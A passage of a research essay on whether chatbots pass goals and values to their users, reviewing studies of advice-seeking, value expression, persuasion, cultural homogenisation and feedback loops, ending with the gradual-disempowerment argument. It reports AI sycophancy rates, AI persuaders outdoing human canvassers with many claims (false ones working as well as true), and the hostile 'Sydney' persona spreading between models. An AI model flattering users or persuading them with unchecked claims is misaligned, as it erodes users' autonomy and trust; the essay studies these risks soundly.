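Strategies, words and opinions are not goals, though they might lead to new goals later, as running for one's health can turn into running for its own sake. The typical participant in the 2026 experiment finished in about 14 minutes, which left little time for such a change.

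## Which goals do AI systems pass on, and do users adopt them?

The girl with the chili plot can learn a goal from a chatbot only if its answers favour that goal and she still wants it after the conversation ends. Researchers know a fair amount about how often people ask chatbots for guidance, less about which goals the answers favour, and very little about what people want afterwards.

### Who asks, and about what?

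Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count of how often people ask a chatbot for such guidance. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026, and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This category usually included questions beginning "Should I" but excluded requests for general information. Of the conversations in it, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

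Probably more than 6% of users ask for guidance at some point, because a sample of conversations will usually miss the requests of someone who asks once a month. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. The two figures are compatible, since guidance would make up 6% of all conversations if a fifth of users asked for it in three out of ten conversations.

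This is good evidence that many people ask, but Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public. Neither figure separates out teenagers, who probably have more goals still to form than most adults. The timing of the questions may matter as much as their number. An earlier Anthropic report, quoted in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), found that people who asked for interpersonal advice were often at a point of transition, such as choosing their next career move. People in transition may have no settled goal that would conflict with the advice.

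A chatbot is also seldom a person's only adviser. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had looked for help elsewhere, and others may have done so without mentioning it. If the girl's aunt and the chatbot both recommend farming, a transcript can't show whose advice she followed.

### What the answers favour

People also encounter a chatbot's values when they aren't asking for guidance, such as when it rewrites a job application to make the applicant sound more ambitious. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 44% in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts, and used another copy of Claude to label the values in them. Claude labeled at least one value in nearly 99% of these conversations.

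Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to guide an answer, whether or not Claude wants anything. If a user complains that her job doesn't suit her, Claude may suggest that she reshape the role, which the researchers would label "personal agency", or use it to build new skills, which they would label "professional growth". Each answer assumes a standard for a good working life, even though neither tells her what to want. An adviser who valued loyalty more than either might have told her to stay and make the best of it.

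They found 3,307 different values. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in 23% of the conversations, and "transparency", in 17%. These are mostly standards for doing a task well, and a user could absorb all of them without changing her life plans. The values that might affect her plans depended more on the subject. In relationship advice, for example, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up unusually often.

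Claude supported users' values in about 43% of the conversations, suggested another way of looking at them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. In most of the rest, the software detected no user values. When Claude was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. Repeating a user's own value doesn't teach them a new one, but it may make them more committed to it.

A chatbot that repeats a user's views can also flatter her. In Anthropic's 2026 sample, Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily, in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, so a user who argues with the chatbot is more likely to keep her original opinion.

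*Values in the Wild* has two weaknesses as evidence about what AI systems pass on. It doesn't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first, so it can't separate teaching from agreement. Claude also labelled its own answers, although human reviewers approved 98.8% of the labels they checked. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) provides some further reassurance about using one AI system to assess another. Across ten systems, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ratings the systems gave themselves on a questionnaire about values, though both sets of ratings could share the same mistakes.

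Researchers often compare AI systems with people by giving the systems questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans. Huang and colleagues doubt that the scores mean much, because language models' answers differ systematically from people's and may not predict how the models respond to real users.

Anthropic has since compared a larger set of real conversations, 309,815 from May 2026, spread evenly over three newer versions of Claude and 20 languages. The Decoder reports systematic differences in values between versions and between languages. But people who write in different languages may also ask for different things. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by giving Claude identical requests in six languages. The answers varied in length and style, but they rarely mentioned local customs or institutions and read like translations from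 English. A student who asks about her future in her own language may therefore get advice that takes little account of how people around her live.

### Where the values come from

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. When a student asks what to do after school, the likeliest continuation resembles what people have written in reply to similar questions. If those people mostly recommended university, the model will tend to recommend it too. If most of this text is in English, that could explain why Claude's answers feel translated, but later stages of training could also be the cause.

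In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a very strong habit. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that encourages the student to one that lists her likely difficulties, and that the chatbot initially gives each answer half of the time. In a standard mathematical version of the method, the odds that it gives the encouraging answer after training are

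(0.6 / 0.4)ᵏ

to one, where k is how strongly the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If k is 1, it encourages her 60% of the time, as the raters would. If k is 5, it does so 88% of the time, and if k is 10, 98%.

Raters also judge an answer within minutes, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most collections of ratings capture such short-term preferences. They found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that left less of the judgement to the user.

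Developers also write down principles and train the chatbot to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful, honest, thoughtful and "caring about the world", and to have good values of its own as well as rules. To train Claude on relationship advice, the company invented scenarios in which users push back, had Claude write two answers to each, and used a separate copy of Claude to grade the answers against the constitution. In a later test, the new version of Claude was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the previous one. But much else changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from this training.

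These accounts explain how each stage can shape values, but not how much each contributes to a given piece of advice. To find out, a developer could ask the model the same questions about careers and family after every stage and publish the answers.

Some of the principles are meant to stop chatbots from passing on goals at all. Anthropic says that good guidance should preserve the user's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even to help them. Respect for autonomy is also a value, and not everyone shares it. If a young man whose family expects him to take over the farm asks a chatbot what to do, it may reply, "What matters most to you?" The question doesn't recommend a career, but it suggests that the choice is his and not his family's.

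### Do people follow the advice?

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

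By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobbies group. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to what the personal advice added than the 75.6% alone. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. These are participants' own reports, and some people may already have been planning to do what the chatbot suggested.

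Following the advice didn't make people noticeably better off. Participants who had discussed a problem felt worse for a while, and by the follow-up their well-being was no different from that of the hobbies group. In another trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), 486 American students either used an app with a well-being chatbot for six weeks or went on a waiting list. Those with the app reported more positive feelings, but no fewer negative ones. The results may differ because the hobbies group in the British trial also had a chatbot, while the students on the waiting list didn't.

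Advice can also fail because it is wrong or because people misunderstand it. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the conditions might be and what to do about them. Those who used a language model did no better than those who used traditional methods.

The British trial is good evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice, but weak evidence that they adopt goals from it, because participants brought the problems themselves. Someone who asks how to sleep better already wants to sleep better, so she learns a method, not a goal. Of the three topics, careers are the most likely to involve a new goal, and people followed career advice least often (65% of the time, compared with 73% for health). A participant who reported following career advice could have decided to become a nurse or just rewritten her CV, so these reports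 don't show whether she adopted a new goal.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring what people want. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about a conflict weakened people's intentions to behave well towards others. But a person who has just fallen out with a friend may already be tempted not to apologise, and a flattering chatbot then only makes it easier to give in. *Tailored to you* also cites a study by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, as Mercier would expect.

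### When users hand over the judgement

Some users go further and let a chatbot decide what is right. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated a case as moderate if the user regularly relied on Claude for moral judgements (e.g. "tell me if I'm a good person") and as severe if the user did so systematically (e.g. "I only trust your ethical guidance").

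Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. The researchers also looked for conversations in which the AI might give users false beliefs or make important decisions for them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users who rated these conversations were more likely than usual to give them a thumbs-up.

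The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have acted on a distorted picture of reality. In 0.018%, users had done something against their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had written and later regretting it ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found no confirmed case of a user making a value judgement that was not truly her own.

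That last result is weak evidence about whether users adopt values from Claude. The researchers relied on users to express regret or resentment, but someone who has fully adopted a value has no reason to regret it and may never mention it to the chatbot again. Although the method can detect values that users tried and rejected, it would probably miss the ones they kept.

It is also hard to say which values are a person's own. Sharma and colleagues treat a judgement as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the user's values, but cultural evolution theory implies that the user learned many of those values from other people. A value she adopts from a chatbot and still holds ten years later may be as much hers as the ones she learned from her parents. It is more practical to ask whether she would have adopted it if she'd had time to think, and whether she is glad to have it.

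### A pound for charity

An experiment with real money provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change what people do for others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with one or the other, usually for about ten minutes, without being told which. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

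In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers. A small effect may have remained, since the results are consistent with Claude having anything from a 2p disadvantage to a 5p advantage over the canvassers. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up.

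Changes in opinion faded in a similar way. In three related experiments on British policy, AI systems moved people's views 12.9 percentage points towards the position the AI argued for. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of this shift remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The donations show that a short conversation changed what people did that day, but they don't show that it gave them a new goal. The researchers had instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. This mainly raises people's estimate of how likely a donation is to help, not how much they want to help. Someone who already wanted to help children could give more because they now thought a donation was more likely to help.

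It is also doubtful that AI systems would be equally good at passing on final goals, because their advantage came from making more factual claims. No number of facts about life as a doctor can establish that a student should want that life for its own sake. In the policy experiments, the more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. An AI system limited to messages of human length and speed made about 12, and did no better than champion debaters who had practised against it.

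### The missing test

None of these studies meets all three tests for a learned goal: persistence without reward, new methods and sacrifice. The donors gave up money, but the effect apparently disappeared within months. The people who followed GPT-4o's advice did so after the conversation ended, but mostly to solve problems they already had. Sharma and colleagues didn't track users after their conversations.

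Longer studies have mostly measured things other than whether users' goals change. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The researchers asked participants how close they felt to the chatbot, how much they relied on it and how much they told it about themselves, but not whether their goals had changed. People may well adopt goals from AI systems without these studies detecting it.

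Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, to learn what they did next. This would be useful, but without a comparison group, researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had given someone a goal or only encouraged it. A person who asks whether to become a nurse, for example, is probably already considering it.

A better study would choose in advance a goal that is harmless, uncommon and possible to pursue in many ways, such as saving old local vegetable varieties from dying out. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups, and each participant would have several conversations over a few months. In the first group, a chatbot would argue that the goal is worth pursuing. In the second, it would explain only how to save seeds and how likely this is to work. In the third, a person would use the same arguments as the chatbot in the first group,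 and in the fourth, the chatbot would talk about something else. If people in the first group came to want the goal more than those in the second, information alone would not explain the difference. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether it matters that the arguments come from a machine.

Before and after the conversations, participants would say how much they would want each of 30 goals if they were certain to achieve it. The chatbot would then stop mentioning vegetables. A year later, an organisation with no obvious connection to the study would offer everyone a choice between £20 and a place on a project to record what elderly gardeners know about old vegetable varieties. The chatbot would never have suggested this project, so anyone who chose it would be giving up money to pursue the goal in a new way, long after the persuasion had stopped. Some places should be anonymous,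 without a certificate or seeds to take home, to see who would take part with nothing else to gain.

The study would have to be large. If 5% of the fourth group and 10% of the first took the place, about 430 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 7% of the first group took it, the study would need about 2,200 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 in total, before allowing for dropouts. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments included 6,923 people as targets of persuasion.

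Researchers would also need participants' consent to try to influence them, and would have to reveal the promoted goal afterwards. Some people would probably lose interest in old vegetables when they found out. A final survey a few months later could measure how many had carried on anyway.

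## Does learning from the same few systems make people want the same things?

The girl with the chili plot copies her aunt, while a girl in the next valley copies someone her own village admires, so the two villages can keep wanting different things for generations. But the girls share a role model if they both ask the same chatbot what to do with their lives.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what a common source can do. Suppose that in each round of learning, people take a fraction m of their goals from an AI system and copy the rest from random people in their own village. If the system favours moving to the city in a fraction a of its answers, the share of villagers who want to move changes according to

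p′ = (1 − m)p + m × a

In one village 80% of people want to move to the city, and in the other 20% do, a gap of 60 percentage points. If m is 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks to about 21 points after ten rounds. The value of a affects where the villages end up but not how fast they become alike. After ten rounds, a system that favours the city half the time (a = 0.5) brings them to about 60% and 40%, and one that favours it nine times out of ten (a = 0.9) brings them to about 87% and 66%. The system doesn't have to promote any particular goal to make the villages more alike, as long as both learn from it.

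How fast this happens depends on m, which nobody has measured for goals. If m is only 0.01, the gap is still 54 points after ten rounds.

The result also changes if the system gives different answers in different places. If it favours the city exactly as often as the people in each village do, the gap stays at 60 points. If it always favours the local majority's goal, it acts like conformist bias, and after ten rounds the villages stand at 93% and 7%.

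A system that learned from both villages together would favour their average, and the gap would close as quickly as with any other shared system, but the smaller village's share would change more. Suppose the village where 80% want to move has nine times as many people as the other, making the overall share 74%. After ten rounds, the large village would have gone from 80% to 76%, and the small one from 20% to 55%. If training exaggerated the 74% so much that the system always favoured the city, the small village would reach 72% in the same ten rounds.

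In this model the villages eventually become identical, because only other people and the AI system influence what anyone wants. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study a similar model of writing style in which each writer also has a fixed preferred style. If writers give equal weight to their own style and the AI system's, the differences between them shrink to half their original size and remain at that level. Villagers may likewise have lasting reasons of their own to stay in their village, such as good land or elderly parents, and these would preserve some of the differences between the villages.

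Convergence between communities can matter even if everyone is happy with the goal they end up with. In the earlier example, ten cultures were very unlikely to all adopt the same disastrous norm because they were independent, and they are no longer independent if they all learn from one AI system. Individuals may have little reason to prevent this. In an extension of their model, Thejaswi and colleagues find that writers who sensibly weigh clarity against their own style still follow the AI system more than is best for the group, because none of them considers how much the others value her distinctiveness. If people don't value one another's distinctiveness, the same convergence is just useful standardisation.

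### How similar are different systems' answers?

The two villages could use different AI systems, but this would keep their goals different only to the extent that the systems' answers differ. If one village's system favours the city in 70% of its answers and the other's does so in 60%, the gap between the villages will eventually settle at 10 percentage points.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 AI systems 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every system. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average score between two different systems ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly the same one, "Empower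 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several systems may therefore add little variety.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar ordinary, varied answers are. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues accept that this isn't a matched comparison, since two answers about the same subject naturally have more in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. By that standard, the lowest scores between systems don't indicate unusual agreement.

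Some of the similarity remains in the fairer comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while pairs of answers from a single system in the original study scored that high two to three times as often.

Neither team could compare the systems with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer systems for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and might give that answer just as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI systems had written most of them.

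The missing comparison matters because a repetitive system reduces variety only if it is more repetitive than the human role models it replaces. In a village where nearly everyone wants to farm, it might not be. The requests in these studies were also mostly for creative writing and ideas, so the scores don't measure how often different systems would recommend the same ambition.

### Do people become more alike when they use AI?

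In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. The first three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the last was an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some participants wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The Indians who saw suggestions took about half of their text from them.

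When people wrote with AI, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unaided style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians'. A computer program correctly guessed a writer's country from the email 83% of the time when people had written alone, but only 60% of the time when they had used AI. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the change, because AI reduced errors about equally in both groups. The similarity scores are less certain than the researchers' statistical tests suggest, because the tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though the same 118 people wrote them.

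Agarwal and colleagues also write that AI shifted preferences towards Western food, but their evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians who used AI wrote that sushi was their favourite, compared with none of the 24 who wrote alone. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet about the same share of Indians chose it with AI (14%) as without (13%). Indians chose Indian celebrities less often with AI (44%) than without (54%), but this difference could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Participants were also paid to complete the writing task, and someone may accept a suggestion to finish it without changing what they like to eat.

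In other experiments, AI reduced the variety of people's ideas as well as their phrasing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to one another. People who brainstormed with AI also produced a narrower range of ideas than people who brainstormed without it.

It seems to matter whether people have an idea before they turn to AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, variety fell when AI helped writers find ideas but stayed close to its normal level when AI only refined ideas they already had. If goals work the same way, students' goals will stay about as varied when they ask a chatbot how to pursue a career they have already chosen, such as beekeeping, but may become more alike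 when they ask what career to choose.

These studies are reasonable evidence that a shared AI system makes people's writing and ideas more alike while they use it, but none measured what people wanted afterwards.

### When AI systems learn from people who learned from AI

In the examples so far, the AI system influences people but changes little itself. In practice, developers keep training new versions on what people write and which answers they prefer. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that people already influenced by AI then produce the data for the next version.

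This loop can turn a small bias into a large change. Suppose half of a population wants to move to the city, m is 0.1, and the system favours the city 52% of the time. If the system never changes, the share who want to move rises towards 52% and levels off. If developers instead retrain the system after each round to match what people want, and training always adds the same two points, the share rises by 0.2 points per round. That adds up to 20 points after 100 rounds, and the share keeps rising. Anyone who surveyed the population at any stage would find the system within two points of public opinion.

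But retraining doesn't necessarily make people more alike. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, a shared system that learns from its users changes the style that writers move towards. If all writers are equally willing to follow the system, though, they end up as different from each other as they would with a system that never learns.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop can also make people too confident. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements and would eventually find the right answer alone. But people also tell the system their opinions, which it combines and reports back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. She then tells the system her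 new, more confident view, and the process repeats.

The group settles on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system's report. A weight of 1 means treating the other's view as equal to one's own. With 100 people, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for a system with millions of users.

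People can count the same opinion twice even when choosing a final goal, which has no right answer. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she is half inclined to leave her village. Its developers train the next version on her conversation and thousands like it, and that version encourages her to go. She may take this as a second opinion, though it comes partly from what she and other equally unsure girls told the earlier version.

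Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play each of 100 people and an authority that read and summarised everyone's opinions. The simulated people debated four topics from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, their opinions on every topic had gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9.

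Opinions moved to one side. If the authority had only reported the average, they should have met near the middle, as they do in the mixing model. The loop may have caused this shift, but copies of a single model played all the roles, so they may have shared a leaning from the start. Real people would also have had different experiences to draw on and could have looked at new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The website switched to a new version of one of these systems three times, and on the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each time. Among the most active 1% of users, six measures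 all pointed to less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The timing suggests that something about the new versions affected what people wrote. It doesn't show that the loop was responsible, because a new version can differ in many ways unrelated to learning from users. If it is better at programming, for example, people might ask it different questions. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and recommend randomised trials, which would be easiest for the companies that run the chatbots. Even then, the topics people raise with a chatbot are only a rough guide to what they want from life.

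### Could AI make people's goals more varied?

Personalisation is the most obvious way to prevent a shared system from making everyone alike. If a chatbot remembers that a user loves her village and hates crowds, it can give her different advice than it gives her cousin. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, writing styles ended up about three times as varied when each writer's AI system learned only from that writer as when every system learned only from the whole population.

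But people may rely more on a system that suits them. Suppose that two thirds of a system's advice reflects the user's own village and one third reflects a worldwide average. With m at 0.1, the gap between the two villages is then about 43 points after ten rounds instead of 21. If people like the personalised system so much that they take three times as many of their goals from it, m rises to 0.3 and the gap falls back to 21 points. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) offers some support for this concern. In its simulation, personalised systems influenced group opinion the most and neutral ones the least, whether the personalised systems agreed or disagreed with users.

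Qiu and colleagues also object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. People would remain different, but each might find it harder to change. A system that perfectly mirrored the villages in the mixing model would preserve the gap between them, but it would never show anyone in either village a way of life they hadn't already considered.

Competition between companies could add variety too, if some built systems for people with unusual values. A religious community, for example, might want a chatbot that takes its duties for granted. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that even one person could meet a wider range of ideas by using several assistants with different roles, though she might also find them distracting. But companies that compete for the same users and train on similar text may end up with similar products.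 It is unclear which effect is stronger, because the evidence on how similar their answers already are is too uncertain.

The best argument that AI will increase variety is that it can tell people about goals nobody near them has. Villages can then become more alike while the people in them come to want a wider range of things. Suppose that everyone in one village wants to farm and everyone in another wants to fish. Then half of the people in each village take up a goal from an AI system, which suggests 20 other occupations equally often. Two people from the same village now have a 26% chance of wanting the same thing, down from 100%, and two people from different villages have a 1% chance, up from zero.

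This depends on the system suggesting all 20 occupations. Suppose it suggested one of them 80% of the time, as often as the newer systems compared time to a river, and everyone eventually took their goals from it. Two people chosen at random would then have about a 64% chance of wanting the same occupation, up from 50% before the system arrived if the villages were the same size. Access to distant traditions therefore increases variety only if the system brings them up or people know enough to ask about them.

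### Can AI systems keep up with changing values?

Even a system that preserves the differences between people could stop their values from changing. Developers try to align AI systems, that is, to make them act on the values of the people they serve. If people's values change but the system's don't, the system will keep recommending what people used to want.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this problem with a model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a record of its user's values and gradually updates it. At the same time, it draws her back towards that record. She also learns from experience which values suit present conditions, and those conditions keep changing. Without the influence of friends and random changes of mind, which the full model includes, the equations imply that if conditions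 change at a steady speed v, her values will lag behind them by

(v / w) × (1 + α / u)

where w is how quickly she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant draws her back, and u is how quickly it updates its record. If v is 1 and w is 0.1, someone without an assistant is 10 units behind. An assistant with α at 0.2 and u at 0.1 increases the lag to 30 units. If the assistant updates four times as fast, the lag falls to 15.

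The three Google DeepMind researchers conclude that alignment should adapt over time. They also describe "trust traps", in which a user trusts her assistant because the two agree, even though what they agree on no longer matches the world around them.

Faster updating works in this model because users also learn from conditions outside the loop. A fishing community that values large catches will notice when the fish run out. Final goals often have no such check. If w is zero, the user's and assistant's goals converge and then stop changing, but their agreement doesn't show whether the goal was worth having.

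Updating an assistant to match people's values is also circular, because the assistant has helped shape those values. In the earlier example, retraining with a bias of two points raised the share of people who wanted to move to the city by 20 points. Developers who wanted their system to follow changing norms would see the rise and update the system to match, even though the system had caused the rise. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe a similar problem for researchers. They argue that as AI tools have become better at measuring where a culture stands, they have become worse at predicting where it will go, because the same technology now influences the culture.

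Developers could try to break the circle by comparing users' values with those of people who rarely use AI. But such people may be unusual to begin with, and they would still learn from friends and colleagues who do use it.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should choose by weighing what her past, present and future selves value. An assistant that tried to follow this advice for her would be weighing future values that depended partly on what it told her now. It can't have influenced the values she held before she started using it, but those are the only ones, and relying on them would hold her to what she used to want.

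## What would decide which goals spread through AI systems?

If growing chilies bankrupts the aunt, her niece will probably reconsider growing them. The aunt may stop talking about the district prize, the neighbours may stop admiring her, and she may have to leave the village. Which goals spread therefore depends partly on what happens to the people who hold them. A chatbot that recommends growing chilies loses nothing when the harvest fails, and it can recommend them again the next day.

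An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that in each round of learning, 30% of the people who hold a harmful goal die, leave or give it up, and that each holder wins over at most 0.2 others. If people can learn the goal only from its holders, it dies out. Now suppose an AI system also persuades 1% of those who don't hold it in each round, and that newcomers replace the people who die or leave. The share who hold the goal, p, then changes according to

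p′ = p − 0.3p + 0.2p(1 − p) + 0.01(1 − p)

and settles at about 8%. The goal keeps harming people and never disappears, because one of its sources is unharmed. Whether the system goes on recommending it depends on whatever else shapes the system's answers.

### A prophecy that died out

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) argues that losing this filter could put humanity's survival at risk. His first example is cake recipes, none of which is millions of words long or kills the cook. We hardly notice these limits because every recipe so far has had to fit in human memory and leave someone alive to pass it on.

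Kulveit's main example comes from the Xhosa, a people of southern Africa. In 1856 a young woman called Nongqawuse prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A disease was already spreading among the herds, which made the prophecy more plausible. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year about 40,000 people had starved. Kulveit knows of nobody who believes the prophecy today, and concludes that the belief disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

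He compares this to disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly it can become. But the limit doesn't protect a second species that the virus infects only occasionally, because the virus can spread without that species. If ideas come to spread mainly among AI systems, people will be like that second species, and an idea could do them any amount of harm without dying out.

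Kulveit thinks successful ideas are more likely to lead people to spend their resources spreading them through AI systems than to destroy themselves as directly as the Xhosa did. People might, for example, come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and hand over their wealth. Having votes and property wouldn't protect people, because they would use both to pursue the new goal, just as Kulveit says the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

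The Xhosa case supports Kulveit's argument less well than it seems to. A commenter on his post pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The people survived but the belief died out, perhaps because everyone could check what it promised. Killing the cattle was also an instrumental goal, meant to bring healthy herds and freedom from the British, so the Xhosa had a reason to abandon it once it failed. A failed promise could discredit an AI system's advice in the same way. Final goals can't be tested this way, so Kulveit's argument is stronger for them than for the Xhosa case.

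The same reader objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed the Xhosa in order to spread, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. If a goal can spread without a group of people, selection no longer protects that group, but it doesn't favour harming them either. Harmful goals would do better than harmless ones only if something else favoured them, such as competition for money or land that people are using. Kulveit's scenario of ideas that attract resources would provide that advantage. Another reader doubted this scenario, because an idea's effects on its hosts usually take a long time to influence its spread. The ideas that spread best among AI systems might then just be odd ones that have little to do with people.

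### Premises and forecasts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden AI takeover.

Their argument about culture has three premises. Cultural variants have always needed human hosts. This dependence has limited the harm they do, because communities with very harmful variants tended to lose out to others. And AI is the first technology that could replace people in every part of cultural transmission, whereas a printing press still needed writers and readers.

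The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second describes a weak safeguard. Competition between groups is probably far too slow to protect anyone from a goal that becomes popular in their lifetime. In the earlier example of parents and teachers, the career goal spread even though its holders had half as many children. The third premise is about what AI could do, but people still take part in most of the process today.

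Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI companions and mentors because these are cheap and endlessly patient, and they expect that people who refuse will find it harder to take part in cultural life. They also expect harmful ideas to develop faster than societies can learn to resist them. In their milder outcome, human culture flourishes but has less influence, as Indigenous cultures do in North America today. In the more extreme outcome, culture changes too fast for people to understand, or actively works against them. They give reasons for these forecasts but no measurements of how likely either outcome is.

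Their best real case is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to adopt in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Other companies' models can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. This is evidence that a pattern can pass between AI systems without anyone intending it. But Sydney was more a manner of speaking than a goal, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, so developers can evidently suppress a pattern they notice and dislike.

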